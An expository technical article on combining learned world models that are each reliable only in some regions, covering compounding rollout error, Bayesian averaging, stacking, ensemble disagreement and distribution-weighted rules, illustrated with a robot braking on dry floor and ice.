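# Combining learned world models that are each reliable only in some regions, to protect planning agents in unfamiliar states

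## Learned world models, planning and errors in unfamiliar states

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Many also predict a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. Engineers train a neural network to make these predictions using logs of each state a robot or simulated agent was in, the action it took and what followed. A state may be a short list of numbers, such as a position and a speed, but in current robotics it is more often a latent state, a compressed numerical description that an encoder network computes from camera images.

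A planner chooses actions by using a world model to predict the outcomes of candidate action sequences, then comparing those outcomes. This approach dates from the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers wrote the predictive model by hand as equations. The usual planning loop is still known by its name from that field, model predictive control. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe how it runs in their open-source research platform. The planner starts from the current state and samples many candidate action sequences. For each sequence, it feeds the first action to the world model, takes the predicted next state, feeds that back in with the second action, and repeats this until the sequence ends. The resulting predicted trajectory is called a rollout. The planner scores every rollout, for example by how close it comes to a goal, and executes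 only the first action or first few actions of the best sequence. It then observes where the robot ended up and plans again from there.

Most planners refine their candidate action sequences before acting. The cross-entropy method, a common choice, keeps the best-scoring sequences, fits a new sampling distribution to them and draws again. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a latent world model that learns from pixels, uses 300 sequences per round for 30 rounds, so each plan takes 9,000 rollouts, mostly of action sequences that nobody has tried on the real system.

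Real robots already plan this way. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up latent world models for robot arms and uses the loop just described to steer the arms towards a goal image. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to rescue an existing controller. When a monitor detects that a Franka arm has stopped making progress, a planner uses the model to search for a short correction, then hands control back. One planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds, and the success rate on the real arm rose from 40% to 60%. The planner samples candidate actions close to the one the controller proposes, because implausible actions take the world model away from its training data, where the search can exploit the model's errors.

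### A robot that has to brake

A robot is travelling at 4 m/s towards a wall, and its planner decides when to brake. On level ground the stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Model A was trained on drives on a dry floor, where μ is 0.8, and predicts that the robot stops in 1.02 m. Model B was trained on ice, where μ is 0.1, and predicts 8.15 m. Each prediction is right for the surface its model was trained on. Neither training set includes an icy ramp that slopes down towards the wall at just under six degrees, where gravity pulls the robot forward exactly as hard as friction holds it back. On that ramp the robot keeps going at 4 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

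Suppose the planner brakes as late as the predictions allow, to shorten the trip. If it uses model A on ice, the robot starts braking 1.02 m from the wall and hits it at 3.7 m/s. If it uses model B on the dry floor, the robot brakes about seven metres too early, which delays it but harms nobody.

Replanning keeps replacing predicted observations with real ones, but here it comes too late to prevent the crash. A tenth of a second after the brakes go on, the robot on ice is still moving at 3.9 m/s with 0.62 m left, and model A now predicts a stopping distance of 0.97 m. The new rollouts all end in the wall, but by then no action can avoid it. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, make the general point that replanning from a fresh state does not make predictions about the future any more reliable.

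### How one-step errors grow over a rollout

Because a rollout feeds the model its own output, an error at one step becomes part of the input at the next. This is compounding error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general bound on it that also covers random environments, and Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give a simple version for deterministic ones. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps, with the same starting point and the same actions. Then

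e_k ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

Here ε bounds the model's one-step error, so from any state the rollout visits, the predicted next state is at most ε away from the real one. L is the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics. If the robot takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the real next states are at most L·d apart.

At each step, the model adds a new error of at most ε, and the real dynamics multiply the existing error by at most L. So e_(k+1) ≤ ε + L·e_k, and since e_0 = 0, the terms add up to the sum above.

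The bound depends heavily on L. With ε = 0.01 and a rollout of 15 steps, it is about 0.05 for L = 0.8, 0.15 for L = 1 and 0.72 for L = 1.2. When L is below 1, the error stays under a fixed limit however long the rollout. When L is 1, the error grows at most linearly, and when L is above 1, the bound grows geometrically, as *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives for latent models. This is one reason planners tend to keep rollouts short.

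For speed alone, braking on a uniform surface has L = 1, because two robots whose speeds differ by 1 m/s still differ by 1 m/s after both have braked for a tenth of a second. Model A predicts a loss of 0.785 m/s in that time. On ice the real loss is 0.098 m/s, so the error is 0.687 m/s after one step and 3.43 m/s after five. By then model A predicts that the robot has almost stopped, but the real robot is still moving at 3.5 m/s.

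Engineers who tested model A on fresh data from the dry floor would have had no warning of its errors on ice. If they measured a one-step error of at most 0.01 m/s, the theorem would limit the error after five steps to 0.05 m/s. This limit doesn't apply on ice, because the one-step error there exceeds 0.01 m/s. Song and colleagues assume that the one-step limit ε holds at every state and action the rollouts visit, and Asadi and colleagues assume it for all states and actions. A test set from the same source as the training data can't establish either assumption.

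### Where a model is accurate

It is therefore useful to know where a world model's error is small. A model's region of competence is the set of states and actions for which its one-step error stays below a stated limit. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, uses nearly the same idea. Predictions are reliable inside the boundary, but beyond it the predicted trajectories drift into outcomes that the real environment never produces.

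The region where a model is reliable consists of state-action pairs, since a model can be accurate for one action in a given state and wrong for another. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on tasks where every state factor and every action appears in the training data, but their combinations are rare. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block, the models' predictions changed too little when the action changed in regions where the training data were biased. This is a problem for a planner because it compares candidates that differ only in their actions.

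Inspecting a learned world model cannot show where it is reliable, because measuring its errors requires the real outcomes. The reliable region tends to lie near the training data and can be small. When Maes and colleagues changed the background colour in a simulated pushing task but not the physics, planning success with two of their three world models fell from 51% to 6%.

A planner tends to query a learned model outside the region where the model is reliable. Jing and Boularias point out that a planner that samples actions at random can query almost any state and action, so the training data would have to cover almost all of them, which is impractical outside controlled settings. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value makes the problem worse, because a plan is more likely to be chosen if the model overestimates its value. In *Modeling What Changes*, Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026)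 tested the same planner with different models on a simulated pushing task. The planner solved every episode with the true simulator and none with either of two learned models, while random actions solved 15%. It was querying states unlike the training data, where the first model predicted that objects would slide 5 to 10 cm with nothing touching them and the second often predicted no movement. After the models were retrained on more varied data, the planner solved 23% of episodes with the second model, which was not significantly better than random actions, and still none with the first. Both models were tiny networks that predicted the moving objects poorly even on familiar data, so unfamiliar states may not explain the whole gap between them and the true simulator.

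Some planning failures do not come from the model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, and let the planner look five steps ahead. The success rate still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, it was 40% on the distant target, so a better model, or a better mixture of models, would have made almost no difference there.

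Low average prediction error also doesn't reliably indicate good plans. Maes and colleagues compared the prediction errors behind successful and failed plans and found that the two distributions largely overlapped, even far from the training data. Averaging over many transitions hides the few errors that change which plan the agent chooses. Any method for combining models therefore has to be tested on the plans it produces in unfamiliar states, because lower error on familiar test data is much weaker evidence that the method works.

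### Keeping both models

The closest example to the braking case on real hardware is an experiment in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026). A Franka arm, using a planner and a pretrained world model, successfully pushed a box to a target in 86.7% of runs. With the same task and planner, success dropped to zero when a hidden weight moved the box's centre of mass to one side, and to 3.3% when a cloth under half of the track made the friction uneven.

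Correcting the model improves success in the changed conditions but can evidently make it worse in the original ones. After three practice episodes, small trainable additions to the frozen network raised success to 90% with the hidden weight and 100% with the cloth. In simulation, however, when the box went back to normal, the model corrected for the hidden weight succeeded in 54% of runs, compared with 85.3% for the original model. The 54% comes from 50 runs of a single trained correction, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

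In the same experiment, two corrections that reduced side-camera prediction error by similar amounts had very different success rates in planning. Suliga and colleagues also trained a correction on the normal box. On the side camera, it achieved 95.3% of the hidden-weight correction's error reduction. When used for planning with the hidden weight in place, it succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 72% for the hidden-weight correction.

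The proposal is to keep both models and weight each by its reliability in the current state. In state s, the combined prediction is a weighted average of the models' predictions, where model i has weight w_i(s) and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Nearly all the weight should go to model A on the dry floor and to model B on ice, so that the planner always uses a model where it is reliable. Fixed weights could not adapt to the surface.

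This works only if the state contains some trace of the difference. In the pushing experiment, the cameras could see the cloth, but the hidden weight left the scene looking unchanged. If ice looks like dry floor, model weights computed from a single camera image can't distinguish the two, and the robot can detect the ice only when it brakes and slows down less than it should. Some methods therefore compute the weights from recent history as well as the current state.

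Local weighting must handle two kinds of unfamiliar state. Ice is new to model A, but model B has plenty of data on it and already gives the right prediction, so the task is to recognise which model to use. The icy ramp is new to both models, and no choice of weights gives the right answer there. For a tenth of a second of braking, model A predicts a speed loss of 0.785 m/s and model B a loss of 0.098 m/s. Every weighted average lies between those figures, but the real loss is zero. Even with all the weight on model B, the better of the two, the planner calculates a stopping distance of 8.15 m. Because the weights always add up to 1, the combined model still outputs a prediction on the ramp, as it does on ice.

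A reliability test can easily miss such a state. On the ramp, model B's one-step error is only 0.098 m/s. If the stated limit were 0.1 m/s, the ramp would fall within model B's region of competence, even though the model predicts a stop about four seconds later that never happens. An error limit that seems strict for a single prediction may be far too loose for a forty-step plan.

An experiment that trains a model on each surface and then tests the combined model on those same surfaces measures how well the weights pick the right model. Evidence about the ramp has to come from tests on a surface where none of the individual models was competent.

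## Why one fixed weight per model fails

The simplest way to keep both braking models is to give each one a single weight and use it on every surface. Statisticians have a standard way to choose such weights, called Bayesian model averaging. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, set out the method and its limits. For models M_1 to M_K and recorded data D, the combined forecast of an outcome y in state s is

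p(y | s, D) = Σ_k p(y | s, M_k, D) · p(M_k | D), where p(M_k | D) ∝ p(D | M_k) · p(M_k).

Here p(M_k) is model k's prior probability, and p(D | M_k) is the probability it gives to all the data. Each model's forecast depends on the state s, but its weight does not. The weight is the probability that model k produced the whole data set, so the method assumes that one model on the list is right everywhere. If that's true and the priors are correct, the average is optimal. If no model on the list produced the data, then as data accumulate, all the weight goes to the single model closest to the truth on average, measured by the log-probability it gives the data.

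Neither braking model could have produced a record that contains stops on both surfaces.

### Ninety dry stops and ten icy ones

Suppose engineers record 100 stops from 4 m/s, 90 on the dry floor and 10 on ice, and each measured distance carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The two models start with equal priors. Under Gaussian noise, an error of d metres lowers the log-probability by d²/(2 · 0.5²). The models' predictions, 1.02 m and 8.15 m, are about 7.14 m apart, so using the wrong one costs about 102 nats. (A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms. Losing one nat divides the probability by 2.72.)

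Model A incurs this penalty on the 10 icy stops and model B on the 90 dry ones, so A leads by 80 penalties, or about 8,150 nats. Model B's weight is then less than 10^-3500. Prior odds of a million to one in B's favour would cut the lead by only 14 nats. On ice, the combined model therefore predicts 1.02 m, the same as A alone, and the robot crashes.

More data in the same proportions only increases A's lead. A balanced record doesn't help much either. With 50 stops on each surface, the lead averages zero, but measurement noise gives it a standard deviation of about 143 nats. In about 97% of such records, one model still gets more than 99% of the weight, and which one depends on the noise.

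The same concentration appears in current systems with far less data. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 statistical programs for each of three tasks, which were to predict US counties' yearly losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires. After 20 observations per task, Bayesian averaging gave a single program a weight of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.998 on the three tasks. The alternative they tested spread the weight over two or three programs, and on the hurricane task it gave almost none to the program that Bayesian averaging had picked. Its held-out scores were practically the same as those of Bayesian averaging, so spreading fixed weights more evenly did not by itself improve the predictions.

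### The best fixed weights

That alternative is a version of stacking, which chooses the fixed weights that give the best combined forecasts on held-out data, without assuming that any of the models is true. In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) prove that when the models' forecasts are clearly separated, each model's weight is close to the share of cases in which it forecasts best. For the braking record, that gives about 0.9 to model A and about 0.1 to model B. These weights reflect how often the robot met each surface in the past, so they don't show which surface it is on now.

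If the planner brakes at the weighted average of the two predicted distances, the results are as follows.

| Weights on A and B | Predicted stop | On the dry floor | On ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (Bayesian averaging) | 1.02 m | stops at the wall | hits the wall at 3.7 m/s |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (stacking) | 1.73 m | stops 0.71 m early | hits the wall at 3.5 m/s |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.59 m | stops 3.57 m early | hits the wall at 2.6 m/s |
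| 0 and 1 | 8.15 m | stops 7.14 m early | stops at the wall |

Equal weights give a stopping distance that is wrong on both surfaces. The only fixed weights that prevent the crash put all the weight on the more pessimistic model, and then the robot brakes far too early on dry floors. A planner could use the whole forecast instead of its average, but stacking would give the same 10% chance of a long stop on every surface. The planner would then have to accept that risk everywhere or brake early everywhere.

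Average scores hide most of the harm from using a fixed weight. Always using the right model would improve on the stacked forecast by 2.3 nats per stop on ice but only 0.11 on the dry floor, an average of 0.33 nats over the recorded mix. Yao, Pirš and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the gain from choosing the best model in each region, assuming well-separated models and known regions. The limit is roughly −ln ρ, where ρ is the share of cases in the largest region, so here it guarantees only 0.11 nats. On ice, the improvement is the difference between stopping and crashing, but an engineer who tested on more data from the same source would see only a modest average gain.

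A model that is worse overall can also be better in some states. In a small example from the same paper, the true probability of an event is x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One model always forecasts 0.5 and the other forecasts √x. The √x model scores better on average, but the 0.5 model is better when x is between about 0.25 and 0.67.

### A lower bound on every fixed combination

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) use two simple cases in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* to show that choosing the fixed weights more cleverly does not solve the problem. Their result generalises a lower bound that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved in 2008.

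Their first case has two inputs, a and b. The right answer is 0 at a and 1 at b. One model comes from a domain that contains only a, and it always predicts 0. The other comes from a domain that contains only b, and it always predicts 1. Each has zero error at home. With fixed weights α and 1 − α, the combination predicts 1 − α everywhere, so its squared error is (1 − α)² at a and α² at b. If both inputs are equally common, the expected error is

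½(1 − α)² + ½α² ≥ ¼,

and α = ½ gives exactly ¼. No fixed weights do better, yet a rule that looked at the input would make no errors. In the braking example the answers are 7.14 m apart instead of 1, so on an even mix of surfaces every fixed weighting of A and B has a root-mean-square error of at least 3.57 m.

The other case uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. There are p domains, each with its own answer, and each model gives probability 1 to the answer of its own domain. In domain k, a fixed combination gives the right answer probability α_k, the weight of model k, so its loss is −ln α_k. Since the weights sum to 1, at least one of them is 1/p or less, and the loss in that domain is at least ln p. Equal weights achieve this limit, which is 0.69 for two models and 2.3 for ten. The lowest worst-case loss that fixed weights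 can guarantee therefore rises with the number of specialised models, even if every model is perfect in its own domain.

These are worst cases, in which the models contradict each other completely. Hoffman and colleagues measured how much accuracy fixed weights lose on real data. They trained three image classifiers on three sets of digits, and the one trained on photographed house numbers recognised 92.3% of new house numbers. Averaging all three with equal weights reduced this to 75.7%, while a rule that weights each model by where its training data lie reached 91.4%. Equal weights did well when the sets of images were similar. In tests with photographs of office objects, the equal average recognised 93.1% of webcam pictures, compared with 91.1% for the webcam model, probably because a model trained on very similar pictures from another camera helped. On pictures from Amazon listings, which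 looked different, the equal average was six percentage points less accurate than the model trained on them.

Fixed weights are reasonable for models that make small, different errors on the same kind of data, but the dry-floor and ice models each make large errors on the other's surface.

### Ensembles of similar networks

Many planning systems use a deep ensemble, which averages, with equal weights, several copies of the same network trained on the same data. The copies differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training examples, so they are all reliable in roughly the same region and none can replace another outside it. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove for a simplified type of network that an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network.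 When models have more parameters than the data can determine, averaging copies may add little that a single larger model wouldn't.

Planning systems mostly use the disagreement between the copies. Where training data are plentiful, all the copies have to fit them, so their predictions are close together. Elsewhere the data don't determine the answer and each copy's prediction depends on its random initialization, so the predictions spread out. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this disagreement to keep rollouts within the states and actions where its world model is certain enough. Disagreement can work well under distribution shift. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, disagreement between networks reliably signalled the growth in error when a simulated climate warmed.

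However, an ensemble's members can agree even where they are wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which compares methods for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. If its members have converged to similar solutions, their predictions differ little even when those predictions are bad.

Five copies of model A, all trained on the dry floor, predict about 1.02 m on ice if their only input is speed. Adding a sensor that reads 0 on the dry floor and 1 on ice may not change this. The sensor reads 0 throughout training, so the parameters that multiply its reading have no effect on the predictions. Ordinary training also penalises large parameters, which drives these ones towards zero. The sensor then has almost no effect on ice either, and all five copies again predict about 1.02 m. Without the penalty,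 these parameters would keep their random starting values, and the copies would probably disagree on ice.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied this mechanism in image classifiers. It compared ordinary training, ensembles of ten ordinary networks, and Bayesian neural networks, which average over many parameter settings drawn from the posterior. Most Bayesian networks use rough approximations of that posterior, but these used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate sampling method that took hours on eight processors even for small networks.

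The Bayesian networks did better on familiar images and often much worse on altered ones. One was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it classified 44% correctly, against 69% for the ordinary network. Among the small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, the Bayesian ones were almost 20 points less accurate on house numbers. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%.

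Izmailov and colleagues traced much of this to linear relations between pixels that hold in every training image. The simplest case is a pixel near the edge of the digit images that is always black. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own parameters, and the training data cannot determine those of an always-black pixel, so they stay as random under the posterior as under the prior. When noise brightens the pixel, these random parameters distort the prediction. Ordinary training sets them near zero, so the noise has almost no effect. Convolutional networks apply the same parameters to every small patch of an image, so an always-black pixel need not cause this problem, but a linear relation that holds in every patch does. A new prior that keeps the undetermined parameters small removed much, but not all, of the loss.

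The braking models had the opposite problem, because their posterior shrank to one model that was wrong on ice. Here the posterior stayed too broad and kept many bad parameter settings in the average, although the network was capable of a good solution. The remedy doesn't carry over to ice either, since a network can safely ignore irrelevant noise in the corner of a digit, but the ice sensor gives the robot its only warning. A Bayesian network would probably predict badly on ice too, but its scattered predictions would at least show that something was wrong.

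Members may also agree because of how networks extrapolate. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives evidence that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. It finds that this constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Copies trained on the same data have the same best guess, so they could converge on it.

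### Disagreement between world models

In recent tests, disagreement between world models has been a good guide to their errors in some cases and a poor one in others. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, trained five copies of a latent world model for a simulated running robot and checked whether they disagreed more where their errors were larger. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a useless one, was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained on the task but 0.03 when they were random. This is a serious weakness because planners often start their search from random action sequences. Not all world models share it. In two other families, the correlation was 0.78 and 0.42 across starting states and actions both near to and far from the usual ones.

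Even when an ensemble's disagreement ranks its errors well, the spread can be much too small to match their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published ensemble of a world model for a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, its disagreement ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the members' spread, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated forecast. Part of the shortfall comes from the rollout procedure, which feeds all five members the same averaged prediction, but the spread was too small even after one step. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in how they process the output of the shared part. Fully separate networks came closer to the right spread but still understated the error. All the data came from one robot walking on flat ground, so the spread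 was too small even on a familiar surface.

Disagreement can also be misleading in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the type of latent world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of learning agents. When they started rollouts in unfamiliar states, the predicted states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The five ensemble members then agreed again, while the gap between the rollout and the real environment kept growing. If the familiar states were also highly rewarded, the model overestimated how well the task would go. An ensemble that predicted physical quantities directly, such as joint positions, instead became unstable and showed high uncertainty. The evidence for the drift comes partly from plots of selected rollouts. If the drift is general, a planner that avoids disagreement could prefer the rollouts that have wrongly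 returned to familiar states.

Outside planning, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that make predictions about graphs, such as users and the links between them. When the test data came from parts of the graph with a different structure, five networks combined estimated uncertainty little better than one.

### Adding every combination to the list

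Bayesian averaging can handle the braking example if the right hypothesis is on the list. With two models and two surfaces, there are four possible assignments: A everywhere, B everywhere, A on dry floor with B on ice, and the reverse. When Bayesian averaging runs over all four, the assignment that matches each model to its own surface avoids the wrong-surface penalties. It therefore scores about 1,020 nats higher than "A everywhere" and gets practically all the weight. The combined model then predicts 1.02 m on the dry floor and 8.15 m on ice.

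This reply is correct, but it brings difficulties, which the Alignment Forum essay *a simple explanation of incomplete models* illustrates with an example. A magician flips coins, using one trick on odd flips and another on even flips. Ten friends offer forecasts. One knows the odd trick and one knows the even trick, but perhaps nobody knows both. Bayesian averaging over single friends can fail. Averaging over ordered pairs of friends works, but there are 100 pairs instead of ten friends. Sensible priors are also harder to choose for pairs, partly because different pairs may make identical forecasts.

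There are K^R ways to assign one of K models to each of R regions, so ten models and 20 regions give 10^20 assignments. The number of observations needed grows much more slowly. If all assignments have equal priors, the average over them gives any data at least 1/K^R of the probability that the best assignment gives, so its total log loss is at most R · ln K higher. For ten models and 20 regions that is 46 nats, less than half the penalty for one wrong-surface prediction. The main difficulty is computing with so many hypotheses.

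If the regions are known in advance and the prior treats them independently, the calculation splits into a separate Bayesian average in each region, which needs 200 weights instead of 10^20. But those weights differ from region to region, so this version of the Bayesian method is itself a form of local weighting.

When nobody knows the regions, the number of possible assignments again becomes unmanageable. Treating each of the 100 recorded stops as its own region gives 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to assign the two models. The best-fitting assignment would use whichever model happened to be closer to each noisy measurement. Yao, Pirš and colleagues describe this overfitting problem for any weights that can vary too freely. The assignment would also give no basis for choosing a model for the next stop.

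Even a very rich class of predictors may not contain every useful combination of its members. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that averages over a vast class of computer-defined predictors. The essay cautions that joining parts of different predictors in this class can produce one outside it, because computing their step-by-step forecasts can require more than the class allows. In *Peirce in the Machine*, Rushing proves that a mixture of experts, a system that combines specialised models by context, can in a limiting case represent more functions than equivalent Bayesian methods.

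A longer list also doesn't determine which model to trust in a region with no observations. If the record contains 100 stops on dry floor and none on ice, "A everywhere" and "A on dry floor with B on ice" fit it equally well. With equal priors, their weights stay equal, and the combined model again predicts 4.59 m on ice. Improving that prediction requires other evidence of where each model is reliable, such as where its training data came from.

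## Weighting models by where their training data lie

A model's training log is one such kind of evidence. If the robot's sensors report ice, and model B's log is full of icy stops while model A's has almost none, then B is probably the better guide, even if nobody has compared the two models' errors on ice. The distribution-weighted rule turns this into local weights. At input x, which for a world model is a state together with an action, model k gets the weight

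w_k(x) = z_k · D_k(x) / Σ_j z_j · D_j(x).

Here D_k(x) is the density of model k's training data at x, or roughly how common inputs like x were in its log. The constants z_k are nonnegative and sum to 1.

By Bayes' rule, w_k(x) is the probability that an input x came from log k if x was drawn at random from a mixture of the logs in proportions z. Unlike the probabilities in Bayesian model averaging, this probability depends on x.

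Suppose 1% of the stops in model A's log happened on ice, too few to affect what it learned, and 1% of those in model B's log happened on the dry floor. On ice, the densities are 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B. With equal z, these densities are also the weights, and the combined model predicts 0.01 · 1.02 + 0.99 · 8.15 = 8.08 m. That is 7 cm too short, so the robot hits the wall at 0.37 m/s, compared with 3.5 m/s under the stacking weights. On the dry floor, the weights swap and the robot stops 7 cm early.

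Where no log has any data, the formula divides zero by zero. Hoffman and colleagues therefore add a small amount η of the uniform distribution U, shared equally among the p models:

w_k(x) = (z_k · D_k(x) + η · U(x)/p) / (Σ_j z_j · D_j(x) + η · U(x)).

This smoothing term has almost no effect near the training data. Far from any training data, the weights approach 1/p, so the combined model approaches the plain average.

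### One set of constants for every mixture

With the right z, the rule has a loss guarantee that no fixed weights can match. Suppose there are p domains, each a distribution over inputs and outcomes, and model k has an expected loss of at most ε on domain k. Hoffman and colleagues prove that for any δ > 0, some z and η give the combined model an expected loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture of the domains. The same z works for all mixtures, so it can be chosen without knowing how much ice the robot will meet.

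The theorem assumes a bounded, convex loss. For models that predict numbers, it also assumes that the same input leads to the same distribution of outcomes in every domain. The hidden weight in the box-pushing experiment breaks this assumption, because the same camera image can lead to different outcomes depending on the weight. A more general version of the theorem allows such differences, but its bound grows with them.

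The proof has two steps. The first assumes that the real mixture has proportions z, so its density is D_z(x) = Σ_k z_k · D_k(x), which is also the denominator of the weights. Because the loss is convex, the combined model's loss at x is at most the weighted average of the individual losses, Σ_k [z_k · D_k(x) / D_z(x)] · loss_k(x). Taking the expectation over the mixture multiplies this bound by D_z(x), which cancels the denominator. Summing over x then gives Σ_k z_k · (model k's loss on its own domain), which is at most ε.

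In practice the real mixture has other, unknown proportions. The second step is to pick z so that the combined model has practically the same loss on every domain. Its loss on any mixture is an average of its losses on the domains, so the proportions stop mattering, and by the first step the common value is at most about ε. To prove that such a z exists, Hoffman and colleagues define a map that shifts weight towards the domains with larger losses. If L_k is the combined model's loss on domain k and η′ is a small positive constant, the map is

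Φ(z)_k = (z_k · L_k + η′/p) / (Σ_j z_j · L_j + η′).

The map is continuous, and its output is also a set of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, so some z maps to itself by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Setting Φ(z)_k = z_k and dividing by z_k gives L_k = Σ_j z_j · L_j + η′ − η′/(p · z_k), so no domain's loss exceeds the weighted average by more than η′. The smoothing term keeps the denominator of the weights positive, which makes the losses continuous in z. It adds at most η · M to the loss, where M is the largest possible loss.

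In the braking example, equal constants already balance the two domains. The combined prediction is 7 cm off on both surfaces, so its squared error is 0.005 m² on every mixture of the two. Model A alone has a loss of 0.51 m² on its own log because it is 7.14 m off in 1% of the stops. The rule's loss is therefore about a hundred times smaller than the theorem guarantees. Setting z to the 90:10 proportions of the recorded stops would raise Model A's weight on ice to 8%, and the robot would start braking at 7.56 m and hit the wall at 1.1 m/s.

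This theorem's guarantee covers the average loss over a domain, but the bound on rollout error needs a limit on the one-step error at every state the rollout visits.

### Finding the constants

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding z. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, point out that general algorithms for finding such fixed points can take a number of steps exponential in the number of models, and that applying Φ repeatedly may not converge. They instead minimise the gap between the worst domain's loss and the z-weighted average loss, max_k L_k − Σ_j z_j · L_j. The theorem shows that this gap can be made practically zero.

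For squared error, this gap is built from differences of convex functions. The algorithm replaces each subtracted function with its tangent, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. It can get stuck in a local minimum, but an engineer would notice because the gap would be clearly above zero. On an artificial problem with known densities, the gap reached zero from every starting point Hoffman and colleagues tried. For the digit classifiers, they needed only 200 labelled images per set and a few seconds on one processor.

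With few models, tuning the constants may not be worth the effort. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove that equal constants give a loss of at most p · ε on any mixture, or 2ε for two models. The same limit holds for using only the model whose training data have the highest density at x. Using a single model may suit a planner better than an average that lies between two real possibilities.

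### States outside every mixture

For an unfamiliar situation, the important case is a target distribution T that is not a mixture of the training domains. Mansour and colleagues bound the loss there by

[(ε + δ) · d_α(T ‖ Q)]^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α), for any α > 1,

where Q is the mixture closest to T and d_α is the exponential of the Rényi divergence:

d_α(T ‖ Q) = [Σ_x T(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1)]^(1/(α−1)).

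This measure is 1 when T and Q are the same. As α grows, it approaches the largest ratio T(x)/Q(x), and the bound approaches (ε + δ) times that ratio. If the robot meets no state more than ten times as often as it appears in the closest mixture, its loss is at most about 10ε. If the robot meets a state that no log contains, such as the icy ramp, the measure is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

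Mansour and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight. If a model is wrong on 1% of its training distribution, and the target distribution makes exactly those inputs ten times as common, the error rate rises to 10%, as high as the bound allows. This is worrying for planning because a planner that searches for high predicted values also tends to concentrate on inputs where the model is wrong.

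Errors in the estimated densities make the bound worse again. If an estimate D̂_k replaces the true density D_k, then ε becomes

ε̂ = max_k [ε · d_α(D̂_k ‖ D_k)]^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α),

and the distance to T now runs from mixtures of the estimates. For large α, an estimate that triples the density of some state triples ε. The expensive mistake is to spread a model's data into places where it has none, because that gives the model weight where nothing limits its error. Kernel density estimation, a common method, does this by design. It places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up, and Gaussian bumps have some density everywhere.

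### Tests on reviews and images

Mansour and colleagues tested a target distribution that was not a mixture of the training distributions. They placed four clusters of points in the four quadrants of a plane and trained two linear classifiers, each on three of the clusters. The target contained all four clusters, and each classifier got at least one whole quadrant wrong. The distribution-weighted rule avoided this by relying on the appropriate classifier in each quadrant. But this target is only slightly unfamiliar, because every cluster was in at least one classifier's training data. The closest mixture also gives each of the two clusters that only one classifier trained on a probability of 1/6, compared with 1/4 in the target, a ratio of 1.5.

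A harder test in the same paper used two models, each trained on 1,000 reviews from one product category, to predict ratings in two other categories. The weighted combination could do significantly better than either model alone. The test did not include an equal average, so ordinary averaging might explain the gain.

Hoffman and colleagues' later experiments do include equal weights. The table gives their results on even mixes of four review categories and on pooled test sets of digits and office photographs.

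| Test data | Best single model | Equal weights | Distribution-weighted | One model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (squared error, lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.61 | not tested |
| Digits (accuracy) | 84.2% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Office photographs (accuracy) | 69.9% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 79.3% |

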